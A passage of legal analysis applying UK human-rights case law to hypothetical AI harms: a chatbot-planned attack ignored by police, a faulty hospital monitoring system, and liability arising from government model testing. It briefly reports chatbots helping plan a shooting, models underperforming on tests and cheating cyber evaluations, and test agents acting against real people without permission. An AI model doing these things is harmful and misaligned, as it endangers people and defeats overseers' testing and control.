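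A woman emails the police to say that her brother, whom she names, has spent weeks using a chatbot to plan an attack on a particular community centre. She attaches copies of the conversations, which mention no date. An officer sees that the brother has no criminal record and files the email as low priority. Three weeks later the brother kills two people at the centre, and their families sue the chief constable.

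The families can point to the danger and to the people it threatened. *Osman* concerned police and a violent man, so the families do not have to show that the police had taken charge of anyone's safety or that the victims were unusually vulnerable. Under *Sarjantson*, it is enough that the police knew where the likely victims would be.

The chatbot matters mainly as evidence. The conversations record the brother's plans in his own words, and Detective Constable Ridley never had evidence that direct. But a chatbot can turn a vague fantasy into a detailed plan in seconds, so the detail proves less about his intentions than it would in a notebook he had filled by hand. The officer also could not assume that the chatbot had refused to help. De Wolfe reports that a campaign group found eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan a shooting.

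Under *Van Colle*'s approach, the police would stress that the brother had no record of violence, had not threatened anyone directly, and had set no date. They would also say they receive many such reports and relatives sometimes exaggerate. Lord Bingham might have thought each point reasonable. But he also said that inertia is no excuse when what officials already know calls for further enquiry, and an email like this plainly does. The families have a good chance even under this approach, and a better one if a visit would have revealed a weapon.

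*Rabone* could still change the result. If experts at the trial agreed that one in 20 people reported in this much detail goes on to attack, a judge who followed Lord Bingham's view of Brougham's telephone threat might call that risk remote. But 5 per cent is the lowest of the figures that Lord Dyson treated as a substantial risk. The missing date also matters less under *Rabone*, because a plan that a man is actively working on is present and continuing. The two approaches are most likely to produce different results in this case, because the police have no strong argument that they owed no duty or lacked the powers to act.

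The police could have visited the brother, searched his home, warned the centre or put an officer outside it. If he had a political, religious, racial or ideological aim, preparing the attack was itself a crime under the Terrorism Act 2006, and they could have arrested him for it. The developer's location hardly matters. The police could have visited him without the company's help, and under an agreement with the United States that took effect in 2022, UK investigators with the right legal order can get data about serious crimes directly from American companies.

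The police might still win if they could show that they had assessed the email properly and put officers on more urgent threats that week, because *Osman* allows for priorities. That argument would be much weaker if the officer had only checked for a criminal record.

The families would also have to sue promptly. In 2024 the tribunal that hears claims against the intelligence services rejected Human Rights Act claims by more than 250 people over the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing because they had sued too late.

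### A hospital keeps using a faulty system

An NHS hospital uses an AI system to monitor patients after surgery and alert nurses when someone is getting worse. In March the foreign supplier emails to say that, since an update, the system has been missing one in ten of the patients it should flag. A manager files the email and tells nobody. The nurses have stopped making routine checks at night because they trust the system. In May a man recovering from an ordinary operation develops an infection. The system raises no alarm, and he dies.

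A court would probably treat the hospital as knowing about the fault, because its manager knew. The hospital could argue, as in *Van Colle*, that the nurses had no reason to suspect anything and that the email did not mention this patient. But the nurses were unaware of the fault only because the manager had failed to pass on the warning.

The size of the risk depends on when the court measures it. If one patient in 20 deteriorates seriously after surgery, the system misses one in ten of those, and a third of the missed patients die, each new patient has about a 1 in 600 chance of dying because of the fault. That is between a fanciful risk and a substantial one, a range Lord Dyson did not address. Once the man has his infection and no alarm has sounded, his chance of dying is one in three.

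On *Van Colle*'s approach, the hospital would ask what its manager should have foreseen in March. He might reasonably have thought the chance of any particular patient dying remote. On *Rabone*'s wording, the family could answer that the danger was present every night the system ran, and that no competent clinician would have left patients to a monitor known to miss one emergency in ten. Their argument would be reasonable, but weaker than the one over the email to the police.

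The hospital's best defence is that it owed no operational duty. It controlled the patient's care, and he was vulnerable while asleep after surgery, but the Strasbourg court ordinarily leaves careless treatment to the law of negligence. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017), the Grand Chamber allowed two narrow exceptions, one where staff knowingly deny a patient life-saving emergency treatment and another where a systemic failure that the authorities knew or ought to have known about deprives patients of such treatment.

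A fault that a hospital leaves in place for two months looks more systemic than a surgeon's slip. But the claim would probably fail, because nobody refused to treat the man and the judges in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes* required a failure in the state's arrangements for healthcare, not just in one hospital. A claim under the framework duty would need evidence that the health service had no working procedure for acting on safety notices.

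The result changes if the patient is in hospital because he is suicidal and the system is meant to detect self-harm. After *Savage* and *Rabone*, the hospital owes him the operational duty whether or not it has detained him. The same fault and ignored warning would then support a strong Article 2 claim.

In either version, the hospital could have taken simple, reasonable steps. It could have switched the system off or sent the nurses back on their rounds, and neither required any power over the supplier. The medicines regulator can also stop the supply of unsafe medical devices in the UK, including imported ones. The hospital could not easily blame the developer either. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, Narayan agreed that government departments remain accountable for discriminatory results from AI they deploy, and it would be odd if a public body were less accountable for deaths.

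Unlike the police and ministers, the hospital owes its patients an ordinary duty of care. The surgical patient's family should therefore sue in negligence, where they don't have to prove a real and immediate risk.

### Does testing make the government easier to sue?

The widow's best evidence against ministers was a warning that existed only because the government had tested the model. A cynical official might conclude that it is legally safer not to test. The Osman test reduces that incentive, because it also covers risks the authorities "ought to have known" about, but it doesn't remove it.

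If ministers closed the Institute, they would still know what it had published, and they could read the developers' own assessments. On Lord Bingham's view, that knowledge could require them to enquire further, though Lord Phillips's narrower reading of the test would be more favourable to ministers.

Even on Lord Bingham's view, a judge would hesitate to say that ministers ought to have discovered a flaw in a foreign company's model when the company was free to refuse them access. Because the Institute relies on voluntary access, the state can learn less about models and has an excuse for not knowing about their flaws.

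Testing can also help the government in court. It is a precaution, and a reassuring result would help ministers much as the psychiatrist's opinion helped the police in *Osman*. However, the Institute has found that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, and its 2026 updates report cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Ministers who know this could not rely on every good result.

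Officials might also keep testing but write vaguer reports. After *Morahan*, in which the patient's notes never mentioned death, a cautious drafter might write "significant harm" when the scientists mean that people could die. A court can look past the wording if the meaning is obvious, but the claimant would have to prove what the scientists thought, possibly from documents the government wants to keep secret.

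The government runs the greatest legal risk when it tests an AI system and ignores the result. If it acts on the result, it can cite the steps it took, even if an attack still happens.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In 2026 the Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It has not said that anyone's life was at risk. If a later test did endanger somebody, the danger would come from the government's own activity, not just a foreign company's mistake. Lady Hale thought in *Rabone* that the operational duty might extend furthest where the state's own activities create the danger, and negligence law also makes an exception for an authority that causes the harm itself.
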